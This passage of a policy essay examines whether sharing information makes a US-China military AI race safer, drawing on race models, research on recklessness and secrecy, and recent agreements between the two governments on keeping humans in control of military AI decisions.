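| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but a military has at least some idea of its own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. They show that sharing information can raise or lower the risk. In the bottom row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, sharing makes them safer. Lower enmity helps more consistently, since halving it reduces every nonzero risk in the table.

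### How well the model fits two militaries

The model fits a race to AGI better than it fits military AI, because in the model the first team to finish decides everything. Militaries adopt hundreds of separate systems over decades, and a country that is a year late with drone software can still catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries pursuing superintelligence, with a winner's advantage that can range from nothing to everything. The advantage from most military software is probably nearer the lower end, where countries have less reason to take risks.

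In the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and precautions do nothing for a team except slow it down. In reality, both militaries would field their systems, and the weaker side's drone could start a war by accident just as easily. Testing the software also makes a weapon more likely to work, so officers have a selfish reason to want it.

In the 2013 model, the higher score also always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, deals with uncertainty and information in races between states. This is closer to the position of China and the United States, because neither government can be sure that a lead in technology would bring victory. Several newer studies of AI races cite the paper alongside the 2013 model.

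The kind of information a rival gets also matters. Armstrong and colleagues considered only knowledge of capability. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing companies, deals with knowledge of behaviour. When the risk of disaster is high, each company would like to stop, but only if its rivals stop as well. If they can't observe one another properly, each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first, so more information would help. Together, these results suggest that two militaries could benefit from revealing how they test a weapon and who has to approve a strike, even if revealing how good the weapon is would make the other side hurry.

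*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, linked recklessness to being behind. Officers and officials in both countries often say that they are behind in one respect or another, so both sides may feel pressure to act recklessly at the same time, even without accurate knowledge of each other.

### The danger of not knowing

The opposite view is that secrecy makes planners assume the worst. *CNAS's Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), by CNAS's head of research, argues that Beijing's limits on foreign access to Chinese data made both countries less safe, because rivals need more information to avoid miscalculating. The argument is reasonable, although CNAS is not neutral here, since its researchers use such data and its reports had reportedly helped to provoke the restrictions.

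The 2013 model doesn't refute it, because teams in the model calculate the odds correctly when they lack information, while real planners who lack a figure may assume a frightening one. Suppose the team with a capability of 1.5 again faces a rival who is really at 0.4. If it knew the truth, it would choose complete safety. But if its planners assume, to be on the safe side, that the rival is at 1.3, they will see a gap of only 0.2 and cut safety to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

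Secrecy can lead a country to overestimate its rival, as it did when Americans feared a "missile gap" in the 1950s. But secrecy is not the only cause, since the Chinese authors in Fedasiuk's survey overestimated American military AI despite all that the United States publishes. More American publications would not have helped them much unless they had also read the material more carefully.

This suggests that how outside analysts present their findings matters as well as how much they publish. A study that reports 9,000 PLA requests without explaining that many are for small, ordinary products may alarm readers more than inform them. A study that separates requests from working systems gives planners less reason to assume the worst and still helps them decide what to watch.

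### Agreements and talks

China and the United States have taken some steps to limit the danger. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. This covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it is narrower than the agreement Triolo describes, which would bar AI from nuclear command and control. A person could still make that decision based on a warning from an AI that had misread a satellite image.

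Wortzel similarly criticises the statement for leaving out conventional war, where the PLA and the Pentagon are actually adding AI to kill chains, and he says software already helps to identify targets for strategic strikes. The two leaders also published no means of checking compliance. Even so, the statement required neither side to give up anything it wanted, and it gives officials in both countries something to cite if a colleague proposes automating a launch.

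During Biden's presidency the two governments held only one formal discussion of AI, mainly about military command and control, according to Triolo. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the Chinese statement gave few details.

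*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming the dialogue and the channel in nearly identical language. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI". Readers who don't know this might think the Americans had agreed to discuss only machines far more intelligent than people. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun.

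Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should *always* be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go much further than the 2024 statement, because it would cover conventional weapons. But it is an American official's account of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering major decisions and notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

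The wording can be read in very different ways. Taken literally, "always" would rule out the automatic guns and missiles that already defend ships against incoming rockets, because a person may be too slow to approve each shot. But "involved" requires little human control, since an officer who approves a target list in the morning is involved in every strike the software assigns that day. Both Maven and the PLA's "order dispatch" could meet that weaker requirement.

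Decision support systems would therefore be a good subject for the new dialogue. Officials could discuss which decisions need a separate human approval, how long the person giving it should have, and what happens when the link to headquarters fails. They could do this without revealing how well any system works, the kind of information that the 2013 model suggests could be dangerous to share. Each side could also explain how it tests such software. Scharre recommends this kind of openness, and thinks spending money on testing would convince a rival more than a declaration would, because it costs something.

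Sceptics doubt that any of this can restrain AI. An analysis from NIPP, an American defence think-tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. It also argues that China gains if talks slow everyone else down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. The objection is strong against a treaty capping the number of military AI systems, since an inspector can't count copies of a program, but much weaker against an incident channel, which requires no counting and slows nobody's research. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, China would want a quick way to tell the United States, which would then have to decide whether to believe it.
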